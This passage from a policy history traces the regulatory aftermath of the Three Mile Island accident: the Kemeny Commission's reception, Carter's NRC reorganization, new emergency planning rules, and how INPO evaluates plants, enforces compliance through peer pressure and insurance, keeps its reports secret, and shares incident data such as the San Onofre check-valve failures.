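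This ambiguity drew criticism. Edward Markey, a Massachusetts congressman who had written a bill to pause construction permits, said the commission had ended "with a whimper and not a bang". He compared its advice to repairing a defective car while it was still moving. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader thought the members had worded their report carefully to avoid clear answers, and pointed to the industry's relief. Peterson argued that the commission and its staff shared some of the mindset they criticized, and regretted that no technically qualified critic of nuclear safety had scrutinized their work.

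Haggerty defended the outcome, saying that the members had looked at only one accident and had no facts to justify stopping a whole industry. Trunk did not see how an open-ended pause on new plants would make Three Mile Island any safer. She proposed a two-year deadline for acting on the report and a five-year probation for the plant's owner.

Haggerty's point is a good argument against a permanent ban but a weaker one against a short pause. The members had unanimously found that the NRC could not assure an acceptable level of safety, and the NRC would license every new plant. They needed to give more justification for letting it keep licensing plants while others decided how to reform it. But Nader's charge of evasiveness was not entirely fair, because the members published their votes and their separate views, so anyone could see that they had failed to agree.

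### Carter's reply and the fight over a single administrator

On 7 December, Carter (1979) accepted in *Remarks Announcing Actions in Response to the Commission's Report* that the commission had found very serious shortcomings in both the government and the industry. But he said the country did not have the luxury of abandoning nuclear power "or imposing a lengthy moratorium on its further use", a passage the NRC later quoted. The Iranian revolution had driven up oil prices that year, and Iranian militants had been holding American hostages in Tehran for a month. The House had rejected Markey's moratorium in late November.

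Carter also declined to abolish the NRC's five-member commission. The Kemeny Commission had argued that a single administrator could direct a large staff, enforce deadlines and take charge in an emergency, while five equals could not. McPherson was the last member to be persuaded, and the testimony of the NRC's own commissioners changed his mind.

At the hearing, Bingham objected that nuclear safety involved so many judgments that several people with different views should make them. Senator Jennings Randolph of West Virginia worried that a president who favored nuclear power could pressure an administrator he was free to dismiss. Kemeny replied that the Senate would have to confirm the administrator, and that voters should settle the country's nuclear policy by choosing a president. He added that the commission would not have recommended an administrator without the oversight committee,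 which was meant to preserve a range of views.

Carter's compromise kept the five commissioners but gave their chairman more power. Under the White House's *Reorganization Plan No. 1 of 1980*, the commissioners as a group would still make policy and rules. The chairman would run the agency from day to day and lead its response to emergencies, according to the White House fact sheet *Reorganization Plan for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*.

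Most of the NRC's commissioners disliked the plan. In *Statement of John F. Ahearne*, new chairman John Ahearne presented Congress with the agency's official position that the plan would make its organization worse and lead to "friction and distrust," though he made clear that he personally disagreed with parts of that position. The General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, was more favorable. In *Reorganization Plan No 1 of 1980*, it endorsed a stronger chairman for daily operations but considered a group better for deciding policy. In May, Carter amended the plan to give the other commissioners more say over senior appointments (*Message to the Congress Transmitting Amendments to Reorganization Plan No. 1*, 1980). The plan took effect that October. Decades later, in a tribute to Carter, the NRC credited his reorganization with streamlining the agency and clarifying responsibilities,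 particularly in emergencies. A tribute is weak evidence that the plan worked, but the agency evidently no longer considered it a mistake.

Carter also adopted the oversight committee, in a modest form. The NRC reviewed a draft of the order in February 1980 and raised only minor objections (Ahearne, 1980). Carter created the committee the next month with Babbitt as its chairman, but it never became a permanent body. Carter also tried to appoint an NRC chairman from outside the agency. In July 1980 he promised in his *Statement on the Designation of Albert Carnesale as Chairman* that Carnesale would bring "strong, concerned leadership", but Carnesale never took office. In 1981 Ronald Reagan briefly made Hendrie chairman again.

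The NRC had meanwhile commissioned its own inquiry, led by Mitchell Rogovin, a Washington lawyer. His group reported in January 1980 and came to much the same conclusions. It found that the main weaknesses in reactor safety were in management rather than equipment, and it too recommended a single administrator. The diagnosis is more credible because the NRC paid for the inquiry and the conclusion was unwelcome to it, though both inquiries drew on much of the same evidence.

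Rogovin's group was more specific about how close the plant had come to disaster. It estimated that if the operators had left the block valve open for another 30 to 60 minutes, a substantial part of the fuel would have melted. About half of the core had already melted, so both inquiries underestimated the damage.

### New rules for emergencies, equipment and licensing

The government changed emergency planning more than it changed the NRC's leadership. Before the accident, the NRC licensed plants without requiring a state emergency plan. Peter Kostmayer, a Pennsylvania congressman, told the hearing that the House had recently rejected such a requirement by a wide margin. In December 1979 Carter put FEMA in charge of planning outside the plants, and in August 1980 the NRC made adequate emergency plans a condition of operating a reactor. The plans had to cover protecting people from airborne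 radiation within about 10 miles of a plant and dealing with contaminated food and water within about 50 miles. The NRC had previously expected planning only for a much smaller area, which at Three Mile Island extended two miles.

Kemeny had wanted each plant to analyze several kinds of accident and prepare a response to each, so that officials could pick the plan that fit. The NRC's fixed zones were easier to enforce. The rule also gave local governments leverage. At Shoreham, a nearly finished plant on Long Island, Suffolk County concluded in 1983 that nobody could safely evacuate the area and refused to take part in planning. The plant had cost more than $5 billion when its owner agreed to close it in 1989, and it never operated commercially. Supporters of nuclear power saw this as a local veto over a federally licensed plant. The county's defenders could answer that it was better to learn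 that a plan would not work before the reactor started up.

The NRC stopped issuing licenses after the accident and formally announced a pause in November 1979. Carter endorsed the pause but asked the NRC to end it within six months. In February 1980 the NRC let the Sequoyah plant in Tennessee begin low-power testing, and in August it gave a full-power license to a reactor at North Anna in Virginia. The pause was shorter than many of the commission's members had wanted. New construction stopped for much longer because utilities had stopped ordering plants. The NRC did not approve construction of another new power reactor until 2012.

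The NRC did not issue new siting rules until 1996, too late to matter much because there were no applications to build plants.

In May 1980 the NRC published an action plan that combined recommendations from the various inquiries. Several of its requirements dealt with what had gone wrong in the TMI-2 control room. Plants had to install an indicator that showed the relief valve's actual position, and instruments that warned when the cooling water was close to boiling. A technical adviser with engineering training had to be available on every shift. Utilities also had to review their control room designs and analyze small leaks. The NRC had already stationed full-time inspectors at some plants, and it extended the practice to all of them.

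The Kemeny Commission had warned about too many rules, but the NRC responded with a long list of new ones. Pigford had already complained that many NRC requirements lacked a sound technical basis and that the agency's adversarial approach discouraged engineers from sharing information. In 1981 senior NRC managers interviewed people at several utilities and concluded that the pace of new requirements might itself have become a safety problem. The agency then set up a committee to screen proposed requirements before they reached the plants.

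The criticism was fair about the volume of rules, but the indicators and the small-leak analyses closed gaps that had directly contributed to a meltdown. There was a strong case for requiring utilities to install a light that showed the real position of a valve, rather than leaving the choice to them.

The commission had also not said how much risk was acceptable. When senators asked what it meant by keeping risks within "tolerable limits", Kemeny said only that the present situation was not tolerable. Taylor doubted that any answer would satisfy everybody. Pigford considered the lack of a numerical goal one of the NRC's biggest problems, because without one the agency could not tell which improvements were worth their cost.

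The NRC adopted such goals in 1986. One of them says that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1 percent to the risk of prompt death that an average person living near a plant faces from all other accidents. If the ordinary risk is about 5 in 10,000 a year, the limit is

0.001 × 5/10,000 = 5 in 10 million a year

A goal like this helps a regulator compare rules, but a plant manager cannot use it to check whether the night shift has grown careless.

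The commission wanted the industry to deal with that kind of problem itself, which required no new law. By the time of the hearing, the utilities had already proposed INPO and a separate center for technical safety analysis, with more than 250 people between them. Pigford thought this showed that the industry's attitude had already changed. Babbitt was less confident and warned that simply urging utilities to pay more attention to safety would not be enough. The commission had told the industry to police itself but had not said how a group of utilities could make a member obey.

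## How INPO was founded, how it evaluates plants and why members comply

The utilities announced their plan for INPO four months before the Kemeny Commission reported, although people often credit the commission with creating it. William Lee, the president of Duke Power in North Carolina and INPO's first chairman, dated the idea to April and May 1979, within weeks of the accident. He gave this account to the commissioners of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in March 1980, and the transcript is titled *Progress, Status & Plans of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (NRC, 1980).

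On 28 June 1979 four industry groups announced a national institute that would set "benchmarks for excellence" for nuclear plants. Chauncey Starr, the vice chairman of the utilities' research organization, agreed to help set it up. He described the plan to NRC staff, and *August 17, 1979 Meeting with Industry Representatives on Establishment of an Institute* (Mattson, 1979) summarized the meeting for the commissioners. The institute would evaluate plants, accredit training programs, analyze operating problems and help utilities prepare for emergencies. Starr expected it to have about 200 staff and to open by January 1980, but its organizers still had to win over some 250 chief executives.

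The commission recommended much the same program on 30 October. According to Nuclear News' *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO* (2026), it also noted that INPO could be a suitable body to carry it out. The utilities formally founded INPO in December. The commission had endorsed a plan the industry had already made. Its report probably still helped, because it made it awkward for a reluctant utility to stay out, and Carter followed it on 7 December by calling on the industry to set safety standards and monitor compliance. Two of the commission's members, Haggerty and Pigford, then joined INPO's advisory council.

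The utilities formed INPO without a government order, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes to copy it, but they acted only after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island.

### A president from the nuclear navy

INPO considered 107 candidates for president and chose Dennis Wilkinson, a retired vice admiral who had been the first captain of the *Nautilus*, the first nuclear-powered submarine. Other navy officers followed, including Zack Pate, a later chief executive who had served for 22 years and commanded a submarine, according to his obituary in Nuclear News.

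Wilkinson had helped set up the navy's formal inspection teams in about 1966, and INPO's evaluations drew heavily on them. He also brought the navy's attitude to standards, telling the NRC's commissioners that if you settle for 90 percent, you will not even get 90 percent. INPO therefore set its benchmarks at the best performance anyone in the industry had achieved, whereas the NRC's rules set a minimum.

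The money came from the utilities. INPO's first annual budget was $11 million, and Lee explained how it divided the bill:

annual dues ≈ $39,000 × (1 + number of sites + ½ × number of reactors)

A company with one site and two reactors would pay about $117,000 a year, which was trivial next to the $700 million TMI-2 had cost. By March 1980, 54 of the 64 eligible companies had paid, and none had refused. INPO then had 36 people, 11 of them on loan from utilities. It soon had 260 people and a budget of $32 million, according to *INPO status and evaluation program*, a monograph from the early 1980s.

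### What happens in a plant evaluation

Wilkinson planned to send teams of about six people to each plant for one to two weeks, starting with teams of eight while everyone was learning. He wanted most members to be permanent INPO staff, but each team would also have someone on loan from a utility for a year or two. This operator would know what a well-run shift looks like, and would later go home having seen good and bad practices at many other plants. INPO still works this way, with 300 staff and about 60 people on loan, according to Gallier (2026), in *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth*, an interview with a senior INPO executive.

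The team watches people do their jobs as well as reading their paperwork. Wilkinson's list of what to examine covered:

- how the utility manages the plant and supports it technically;
- training, and whether operators can run the plant both routinely and in an emergency;
- operating practices, procedures and maintenance;
- the utility's own audits and quality checks;
- emergency planning and protection from radiation;
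- the physical condition of the plant.

INPO's plant evaluations could reveal much more than an operator's license examination. The crew at TMI-2 had passed their examinations, and Metropolitan Edison had left a leaking valve and water in its air lines uncorrected. A team that looked at maintenance and watched the control room would have had a reasonable chance of noticing such problems, though nobody can know whether it would have.

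INPO compares what the team sees with a set of performance objectives, each with more detailed criteria. An early report on a Georgia Power plant, kept in the NRC's files, shows how evaluators listed their findings and recommendations under the relevant objective. They found, for example, that the plant needed a program to cut its radioactive waste further. They could also record a "Good Practice", but only if it was unusual enough for other utilities to learn from. They left out whatever the plant did only as well as others, so most of the findings were criticisms, and a reader who didn't know this could easily conclude that an ordinary plant was a bad one.

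These reports were fairly short. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Further response to FOIA request for documents from INPO & NRC* (2020) lists more than a dozen from 1981 to 1983, nearly all between 26 and 53 pages long. By the end of 1981 INPO had evaluated 50 operating stations.

INPO takes its findings to the utility's top management. Jeff Place, the executive in Gallier's interview, says that when a plant falls well short, INPO now documents the gap and its causes as an "area for improvement" and then works with the plant to close it. In 1991 INPO returned to each plant about every 17 months. Today it also collects data continuously from all its plants and sorts the plants into four categories by how much attention they need. Just under 70 percent are in the category that needs the least attention.

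In 1980, Wilkinson had not decided whether to grade plants. He told the commissioners that INPO could eventually use pass and fail, or A, B and C, but that at first he would rather just tell a utility what needed fixing. INPO later adopted a single number for each plant's overall performance. Accounts from INPO's first decades generally describe five grades, with 1 the best, while more recent ones describe four, with 4 for a plant with significant operational problems. INPO does not publish the grades, so outsiders cannot easily tell exactly when the scale changed.

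The utilities' chief executives see one another's grades. *Hostages of Each Other*, by the political scientist Rees, is the main academic study of INPO. It describes an annual meeting at which INPO's president showed the executives how each utility had scored, by name. An executive whose plant had done badly had to sit through this with others who ran the same kind of plant and knew what the grade meant.

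### Training, and how far the NRC relies on INPO

INPO also accredits the programs that train operators, maintenance workers and technical staff. A utility analyzes what each job involves and then builds a course around those tasks. The National Nuclear Accrediting Board decides every six years whether to renew a program's accreditation. The board has 16 to 24 members from the nuclear industry, universities and industrial training outside the nuclear field, along with people the NRC nominates. Five members sit on each case, and at least three must come from outside the nuclear utilities.

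Accreditation is the only part of INPO's work tied directly to federal regulation. Each year the NRC checks that INPO's process still meets the intent of the agency's training rule. Scott Morris, a former NRC official, described this as delegating some of the agency's authority to INPO (Camacho, 2026, *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*).

Lee had hoped for this kind of arrangement from the start, and on a larger scale. The NRC already accepted a private engineering code for pressure vessels and pipes, and he thought it might one day treat INPO's benchmarks the same way. Ahearne, then the NRC's chairman, replied that the agency had to do its own work unless it formally concluded that another mechanism met the law's requirements.

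The NRC never officially reached that conclusion about plant evaluations. In 1990 two congressmen, Kostmayer and Markey, asked Congress's auditor, GAO, whether the agency was relying on INPO anyway. According to GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), the NRC was not using INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections. NRC inspectors stationed at the plants had to read INPO's reports but could not keep copies or base regulatory action on them.

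The auditors did find one earlier case in which the NRC relied on INPO. The NRC used to send teams of six to ten inspectors to examine how utilities managed their plants. It did ten of these inspections in 1981, then cut them to between three and six a year because INPO was doing similar reviews, which NRC staff considered more thorough. The cut was small compared with the roughly 6,000 other inspections the NRC did each year, but it shows how a regulator can come to depend on a private body.

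### Shared fate and peer pressure

INPO has no legal power over its members, so it cannot fine a utility or shut down a reactor. Why do companies accept its inspections and spend money on its recommendations?

Rees argues in *Hostages of Each Other* that the utilities complied because they understood, after Three Mile Island, that an accident at the worst plant could turn the public and the government against all of them. He calls the result "communitarian regulation", in which the utilities came to share a view of how a responsible company runs a reactor and put pressure on any company that fell short of it.

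Shared fate by itself does not make a utility careful. Suppose that a serious accident would cost each of 40 utilities $1 billion, and that one of them could reduce the chance of an accident at its plant by 1 in 1,000 by spending $5 million. The expected savings would be

for that utility: 0.001 × $1 billion = $1 million

for all 40 together: 40 × $1 million = $40 million

The utility would be better off keeping its $5 million, even though the industry would gain eight times that amount. (In reality, the utility that had the accident would lose much more than the others, so its incentive to spend the money would be stronger.) Shared fate gives the other 39 utilities a good reason to find out how that utility runs its plant and to press it to improve. INPO lets them do both, because its teams find the weak plants and its meetings expose those plants' chief executives to pressure from their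 peers.

The pressure works partly because utilities with regional monopolies can admit a bad grade to one another without losing customers. Evaluators who have run reactors are also harder to dismiss than officials working from a checklist. An anonymous reader of a nuclear blog recalled fighting the NRC when that seemed justified but going to great lengths to please INPO. This is only one anecdote, but it fits Rees's account.

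### Insurance and pooled liability

The founders also wanted a financial penalty. The utilities were setting up a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), to help pay for replacement electricity after an accident. In August 1979 they expected to make participation in INPO a condition of coverage.

By March 1980 they had softened the plan. Their lawyers had warned that refusing to insure companies outside INPO might break antitrust law, so a utility would not have to belong to INPO to buy its first policy, though it would probably have to belong later to stay insured. This surprised several NRC commissioners, who had thought INPO's inspections would decide whether a utility could get insurance. Lee said he was not worried about the exact size of the penalty. A bad evaluation would also affect a utility's ability to borrow, among other things.

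The first policies were quite limited. They paid nothing for the first six months after an accident, then $2 million a week for a year and $1 million a week for another year:

52 × $2 million + 52 × $1 million = $156 million

That was about a sixth of the $966 million that the Kemeny Commission's study had estimated TMI-2's replacement power would cost. Peter Bradford, one of the commissioners, compared it to insuring a car for $300,000 with a $200,000 deductible. The estimated premium was $1.7 million a year per reactor, many times what a utility paid INPO.

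Insurance can make a company careless, because somebody else pays for part of the damage. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that insurance reduces harm only when the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh this effect. NEIL had two advantages here. It paid nothing until after a long wait, which left the utility with a large loss of its own. Its members could also face an extra bill after an accident, so they had a direct interest in how well the others ran their plants.

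The tie to INPO became closer. GAO found in 1991 that NEIL was receiving INPO's evaluations, but the other insurers it asked about were not. Camacho reported in 2026 that insurers use INPO's practices as a key reference when deciding whether to cover a reactor and what to charge. Devanney, a blogger and strong critic of American nuclear regulation, thinks a plant outside INPO would be nearly impossible to insure. If so, operators have little practical choice about joining, though membership is legally voluntary.

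Devanney puts even more weight on the Price-Anderson Act, the 1957 law that limited the industry's liability. Since Congress amended it in 1975, the law has also made reactor owners insure one another. If an accident does more damage to the public than the first layer of insurance covers, every owner has to contribute for each of its reactors, wherever the accident happened. Devanney calls this a "suicide pact" and says the utilities understood it only after Three Mile Island.

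This probably exaggerates its importance in 1979. An owner could then owe at most $5 million per reactor for one accident, much less than it stood to lose if its own plants were closed by the government. Congress raised the limit to $63 million in 1988, which gave utilities a stronger reason to watch one another, but by then INPO had been running for more than eight years.

Devanney admires INPO's inspectors but argues that the large utilities control it and have little reason to welcome new competitors. INPO also has no rival, so nothing forces it to weigh the cost of what it asks for. He would have competing inspection firms report to the insurers, as they do in shipping. Competition might well lower the cost, but a plant that can choose its inspector may choose a lenient one. Devanney would therefore require insurers to approve the inspectors, which would work only if the insurers cared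 more about preventing accidents than about winning business.

### The regulator in the background

Every INPO member also needs a license from the NRC. A utility that ignores INPO might tolerate its peers' disapproval, but it cannot ignore an agency that can close its plant. Utilities must report significant safety problems to the NRC, including those that INPO's evaluators find. The 1987 Peach Bottom case showed how much more INPO could do with federal power behind it.

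The prospect of more NRC rules also gave utilities a reason to comply with INPO. At the 1980 meeting, Lee complained about the number of new orders and cited an estimate that one action plan would take 13,000 person-years of work. If INPO did its job well, the industry could argue more strongly for fewer federal rules. Bradford warned that this was risky because self-regulating groups sometimes end up protecting "the lowest common denominator".

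Most of the eligible companies had paid their INPO dues before NEIL sold a policy, so insurance cannot fully explain why they joined, though they had known for months that coverage would probably depend on membership. Joining was also cheap. Following INPO's recommendations can cost far more, and grades, premiums and the threat of federal action are likely to matter most in getting companies to do so.

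The NRC now seems to be relying more on INPO. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, worked at INPO on loan from a utility before returning to the NRC. He told Camacho that INPO's process is "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does", and has cited the industry's strong safety culture to justify plans for fewer federal inspections. But INPO's authority has always depended partly on the NRC, so weakening the NRC could weaken INPO too.

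### Why the reports are secret

INPO's leaders were at first open to publishing its plant evaluations. Wilkinson told the NRC's commissioners in 1980 that he expected the reports to be "part of the public record". Lee corrected him slightly, saying that each utility would decide, but added that every one he had asked was willing to publish. In June 1981 the NRC asked all plants to file their reports with the agency, partly so that it could answer questions from the public (Eisenhut 1981, in *INPO Plant Specific Evaluation Reports*).

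This openness did not last. By 1991 the NRC's inspectors were reading the reports at the plants and leaving them there. In a March 1994 letter to the NRC, INPO described evaluations as private between itself and the utility concerned.

INPO officials gave GAO several reasons for not publishing the reports. They said the reports measure plants against excellence and concentrate on shortcomings, so publishing them would punish utilities for aiming high. They also said people would be less frank with evaluators. A utility facing public criticism, they argued, would become defensive and do only what the rules required, and INPO would turn into another regulator.

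The main legal fight was over different documents, INPO's reports on incidents at plants. INPO gave these reports to the NRC on condition that the agency keep them confidential. In 1984 the Critical Mass Energy Project, part of Ralph Nader's group Public Citizen, requested them under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone ask for federal records but exempts confidential business information.

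In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1990), heard in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, INPO and the NRC submitted sworn statements that workers would speak less openly about their own and their colleagues' mistakes if the public could read INPO's reports. INPO added that it would stop sharing the reports voluntarily. Critical Mass replied that utilities already had to file public incident reports, which often admitted human error and which the NRC accepted as truthful. It also argued that workers had more to fear from their employers, who already received INPO's reports, than from the public. If INPO stopped cooperating, Critical Mass said, the NRC could demand the reports.

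The judge ruled for INPO on the ground that forcing disclosure would damage its working relationship with the NRC. He did not decide whether publicity would make people less candid, which he thought no number of witnesses could settle in advance.

After another appeal, the full federal appeals court in Washington took up the case. The D.C. Circuit's *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Com'n* (1992) held that information given to the government voluntarily is confidential if the provider would not customarily release it to the public. The vote was seven to four, according to the Department of Justice's *New Leading Case Under Exemption 4* (1992), and Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the future Supreme Court justice, wrote the dissent. In March 1993 the Supreme Court declined to review the decision, according to the Department of Justice's *Supreme Court Lets Critical Mass Stand* (1993).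 The ruling protected INPO's reports from this kind of request, but it did not depend on showing that secrecy makes plants safer.

Secrecy had already kept some information from the public. GAO found about 12 occasions in two years when the NRC decided not to issue a public notice because INPO had privately warned the industry. These were a small share of the roughly 90 notices the NRC issued each year, and many of the underlying facts were available in the utilities' own filings. GAO still recommended that the NRC publish its notices whether or not INPO had already warned the industry.

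Late in 1993 Public Citizen obtained some of INPO's plant evaluations without its permission and released them. Public Citizen compared 56 INPO reports with the NRC's public assessments of the same plants and concluded that the NRC had failed to address problems INPO had raised in all eight areas it evaluated, according to Energy Daily's *Public citizen slams NRC on nuclear inspections*. Two senators asked the NRC to explain the differences at Millstone and Davis-Besse, which were in their states. Some differences were inevitable, because INPO judged plants against a standard of excellence and the NRC checked whether they met minimum requirements. But people living near these plants had been able to see only the NRC's assessments, which were more favorable.

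The case for secrecy is strongest for what a worker tells an evaluator about a colleague's mistake, and weaker for a plant's overall grade. INPO's early reports suggest that its fears about publicity were somewhat overstated, because its teams criticized plants freely in 1981, when the NRC was asking utilities to file the results. The teams might have been franker if the results had stayed private, but there is no good way to check.

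### Reactor startups and INPO in 2026

INPO, which now has 22 members, says that every organization licensed to build or operate a commercial nuclear plant in the United States has kept up its membership. For decades nearly all of these companies were utilities with similar businesses, but in 2026 a group of startups put voluntary membership to a harder test.

The Department of Energy had chosen nine companies for a pilot program to get new kinds of reactors running quickly. Camacho found in April that only one of them, Natura Resources, had joined INPO's program for reactor suppliers, which is a looser arrangement than full membership. Oklo hoped to join that year. Aalo Atomics said it was too early to commit because it did not yet know how the NRC would oversee very small reactors. Deep Fission and Last Energy said they might join, and the other four did not respond or did not say whether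 they would.

Some of their hesitation was reasonable. INPO developed around large conventional reactors, and most of the startups had never built a reactor. They were also competing for investors and had designs to protect, so INPO was negotiating the nondisclosure agreements that some developers required before they would talk. Morris pointed out that they were businesses trying to make money and would question anything that did not help them do so. Place answered that reliability pays, since recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million, though that argument is more persuasive to a company that already sells electricity.

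The pilot companies needed neither INPO's approval nor a license from the NRC, because the Department of Energy authorized their reactors itself. Four of the reactors reached criticality, a self-sustaining chain reaction, by the program's deadline of 4 July, and a fifth soon afterward, according to TRTR (2026), an association of research reactors. They ran at essentially zero power, so they built up far less radioactive material than a commercial plant does, and an accident would have been much less dangerous.

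TerraPower, which Bill Gates helped found, joined INPO in July as an operating member, the first developer of advanced reactors to do so. It was already in the supplier program and was not one of the nine pilot companies. Its 345-megawatt plant in Wyoming has an NRC construction permit and will need an operating license, so TerraPower will have to meet the NRC's training rule. The company also has an agreement with Meta for up to eight more plants by 2035, according to TerraPower's *CEO Statement* (2026). An accident anywhere in the industry could put those plants at risk.

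TerraPower's incentives are therefore much like those of a traditional utility. The owner of twenty working reactors could lose a great deal because of a startup's mistake, so shared fate gives established companies a strong reason to want newcomers in INPO. A startup with a single prototype has less to lose if the public turns against nuclear power, which gives it a much weaker reason to join.

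## How INPO collects and shares incident data

Dunn's 1978 warning never reached the operators at Three Mile Island because nobody was responsible for getting it to them. Soon after the accident, the utilities' new Nuclear Safety Analysis Center began designing a system to prevent this from happening again. INPO joined the work in early 1980 and took over the system's management in 1981. It became known as the Significant Event Evaluation and Information Network (SEE-IN).

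There was already plenty of information to share. Federal rules required plants to send the NRC a licensee event report whenever certain things went wrong. Plants filed 900 of these in 1973 and 4,900 in 1981, because more reactors were running and the reporting requirements had become stricter. If reading one report took half an hour, a utility that wanted to learn from all of them would need

4,900 × 0.5 hours = 2,450 hours a year

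which is more than a full-time job, and some 40 utilities would be doing the same reading. INPO could do it once for everyone. In NRC's *Use of INPO SEE-IN Program (Generic Letter No. 82-04)* (1982), the agency encouraged utilities to rely on INPO for this first sorting. Each utility still had to work out which lessons applied to its own plant and act on them.

### From a plant's report to a recommendation

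INPO's *Significant Event Evaluation and Information Network (SEE-IN) Program Description* (1982) describes the procedure. A plant mailed its event report to INPO and the NRC at the same time, so INPO did not have to wait for the agency to release it. Urgent news went on Nuclear Notepad, an early electronic message system that staff reached from a computer terminal over a telephone line. INPO asked utilities to post important events there promptly and to check it every day. If INPO heard about an event that a plant had not posted, it asked the plant to post it or to let INPO post a preliminary notice.

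An experienced reviewer then sorted each report into one of three groups: significant, not significant, or significant only if further checks confirmed it. Several things made an event significant automatically, including:

- two or more failures with a common cause;
- three or more failures that routine testing could easily have missed;
- an event that could have been a greater threat under different plant conditions;
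- errors that came from a fundamental misunderstanding of how the plant behaves.

The 1977 near miss at Davis-Besse would have met at least the last two criteria, because the operators misunderstood the pressurizer level and the reactor was running at low power. By contrast, a small leak from a valve's packing or the failure of one pump with a working backup did not normally count as significant.

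A second reviewer checked every report that the first had marked not significant. Suppose each reviewer would overlook one significant event in ten. If their mistakes were independent, both would overlook only

0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, or one in a hundred

But both reviewers read the same report, so if the plant had left out a crucial detail, both could easily miss it. INPO knew that an event's importance was not always clear from the paperwork, so each utility named a contact whom reviewers could call with questions.

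INPO expected 3 to 4 percent of events, or roughly 150 to 200 a year, to reach the next stage. It quickly sent members a short significant event report (SER) on each one, then analyzed the event with the affected utility. The analysts looked for similar events elsewhere and checked whether a supplier or the NRC was already dealing with the problem. After a major event, an INPO team might spend two to five days at the plant.

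If the analysis showed that other plants needed to act, INPO normally issued a significant operating experience report (SOER). The report explained what had happened, why it mattered and what plants should do. INPO marked it red, yellow or green to show how urgently plants should review it. The recommendations described what a plant needed to achieve, and the utility worked out the details. INPO's evaluation teams later checked what each plant had done in response.

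The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), INPO's international counterpart, uses the same two kinds of report. According to its *Significant Operating Experience Reports (SOERs)*, WANO expects members to carry out an SOER's recommendations, while SERs are advisory.

| Report | Who writes it | Who can read it | What other plants have to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensee event report | The plant, by law | Anyone | Nothing |
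| NRC information notice | The NRC | Anyone | Check whether it applies to them |
| Operations and maintenance reminder | INPO | Members and participants | Consider a practical lesson from a lesser event |
| SER | INPO | Members and participants | Review the lessons and act where they apply |
| SOER | INPO | Members and participants | Respond to the recommendations and show evaluators what they did |

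### The check valves at San Onofre

On 21 November 1985 a transformer failed at San Onofre Unit 1 in California, which was running at 60 percent power. According to the NRC, the plant lost all its alternating-current power for four minutes and all water to its steam generators for three. The pipes that carried this water had check valves, which let water through in one direction and swing shut if the flow reverses. Five of these valves failed to close, so water drained backward out of the pipes. When pumps refilled them, a violent pressure shock, called a water hammer, damaged the plant. All five valves had failed within less than a year, and NRC investigators found that nobody had noticed.

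The check valves were hard to monitor. In *Aging and Service Wear of Check Valves*, a draft report from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, Haynes (1990) explained that normal flow can make a valve's disc flutter, which gradually wears out its hinge. The tests that plants then used could not detect the flutter or the wear before the valve failed.

San Onofre clearly met INPO's criteria for a significant event, since several valves had failed and routine testing had missed all of them. The NRC sent every plant a notice about the event but required no reply or specific action. In 1986, after San Onofre and other check-valve failures, INPO issued SOER 86-03. It recommended that plants review whether their check valves suited where they were installed, and that they set up a program to inspect and maintain them.

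This changed how the industry looked after check valves. Utilities formed a group, which had three commercial monitoring systems tested at a laboratory in Utah. Haynes found that no single method could detect all of a valve's position, movement and leakage, but that combining listening for sounds with either ultrasound or magnetic sensors could. According to *Check Valve Wear Quantification for Improved Cost Effectiveness* (2003), a paper for an industry symposium, plants were still running programs based on INPO's recommendations 17 years later. The programs covered important valves, including those outside the plant's required testing program.

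San Onofre itself was slow to improve its valve testing. In 1987 the plant's safety engineers decided that its testing program was generally adequate to cover the industry's recommendations, and in 1988 they decided that a related NRC notice required no action. Both times, they missed that some valves meant to stop reverse flow had never been tested for it. When NRC inspectors examined San Onofre's two newer reactors in the spring of 1992, they found that the check-valve program still seemed to be in its early stages.

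The inspection led the plant to expand its supplementary program from 36 valves to around 300 within about three weeks, though many of these were on air lines and some were already in the regular testing program. Staff also tested valves in the backup water supply for reverse flow for the first time, and the valves passed. The inspectors found no significant safety problem and expected the finished program to be comprehensive. But the lesson had taken more than six years to reach these two reactors, which were next to the one where the valves had failed.

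INPO's evaluators were supposed to check how plants responded to SOERs. Their reports are private, so the public cannot tell whether the evaluators missed the gaps at San Onofre or found them and failed to get them fixed. Other plants did better. At one, the NRC found that staff were reviewing industry information on check valves effectively and that all levels of management were involved.

### The reliability database

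SEE-IN was designed to find important events, but a gradual increase in failures of one type of pump might not show up in any single event. To detect such trends, INPO had the Nuclear Plant Reliability Data System (NPRDS), a database that plants had contributed to voluntarily since 1974. INPO took it over in January 1982. An early plan for improving it, *Nuclear Plant Reliability Data System Long Range Action Plan*, put the database's coverage at 78 reactors with 6,000 to 7,000 components each, or about half a million components in total.

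A plant described each component when it went into service and filed a report whenever the component failed. Plants could then look up how the same equipment had failed at other plants, compare their failure rates with the industry's, or find someone with a spare part to lend.

Pooling the data is especially useful for rare failures. Suppose that a certain type of pump fails on average once every 50 years at each plant. A utility with one reactor might never see it happen, but across 78 reactors there would be

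78 ÷ 50 ≈ 1.6 failures a year

This works only if the plants use similar pumps and mean the same thing by "failure". NPRDS had trouble with the meaning of "failure". If a pump stopped because another part that the database didn't cover had broken, the database still showed a pump failure. INPO's staff checked whether reports were complete and understandable, but not whether they belonged in the database.

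Too few utilities were taking part, and the plan acknowledged that this made the data less credible. If plants reported only half their pump failures, the pumps would look twice as reliable as they were. Many utilities did not think the benefits justified the work, so the plan suggested simplifying the forms, freezing the requirements for a while and giving rebates to plants that participated well.

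The plan also used the threat of regulation. In July 1983 the NRC had relaxed its requirements for licensee event reports because it expected NPRDS to collect the information on component failures that it would no longer receive. Participation was voluntary, but the NRC warned that it might write new rules if utilities did not cooperate. According to the plan, utilities would then lose control over what they had to report.

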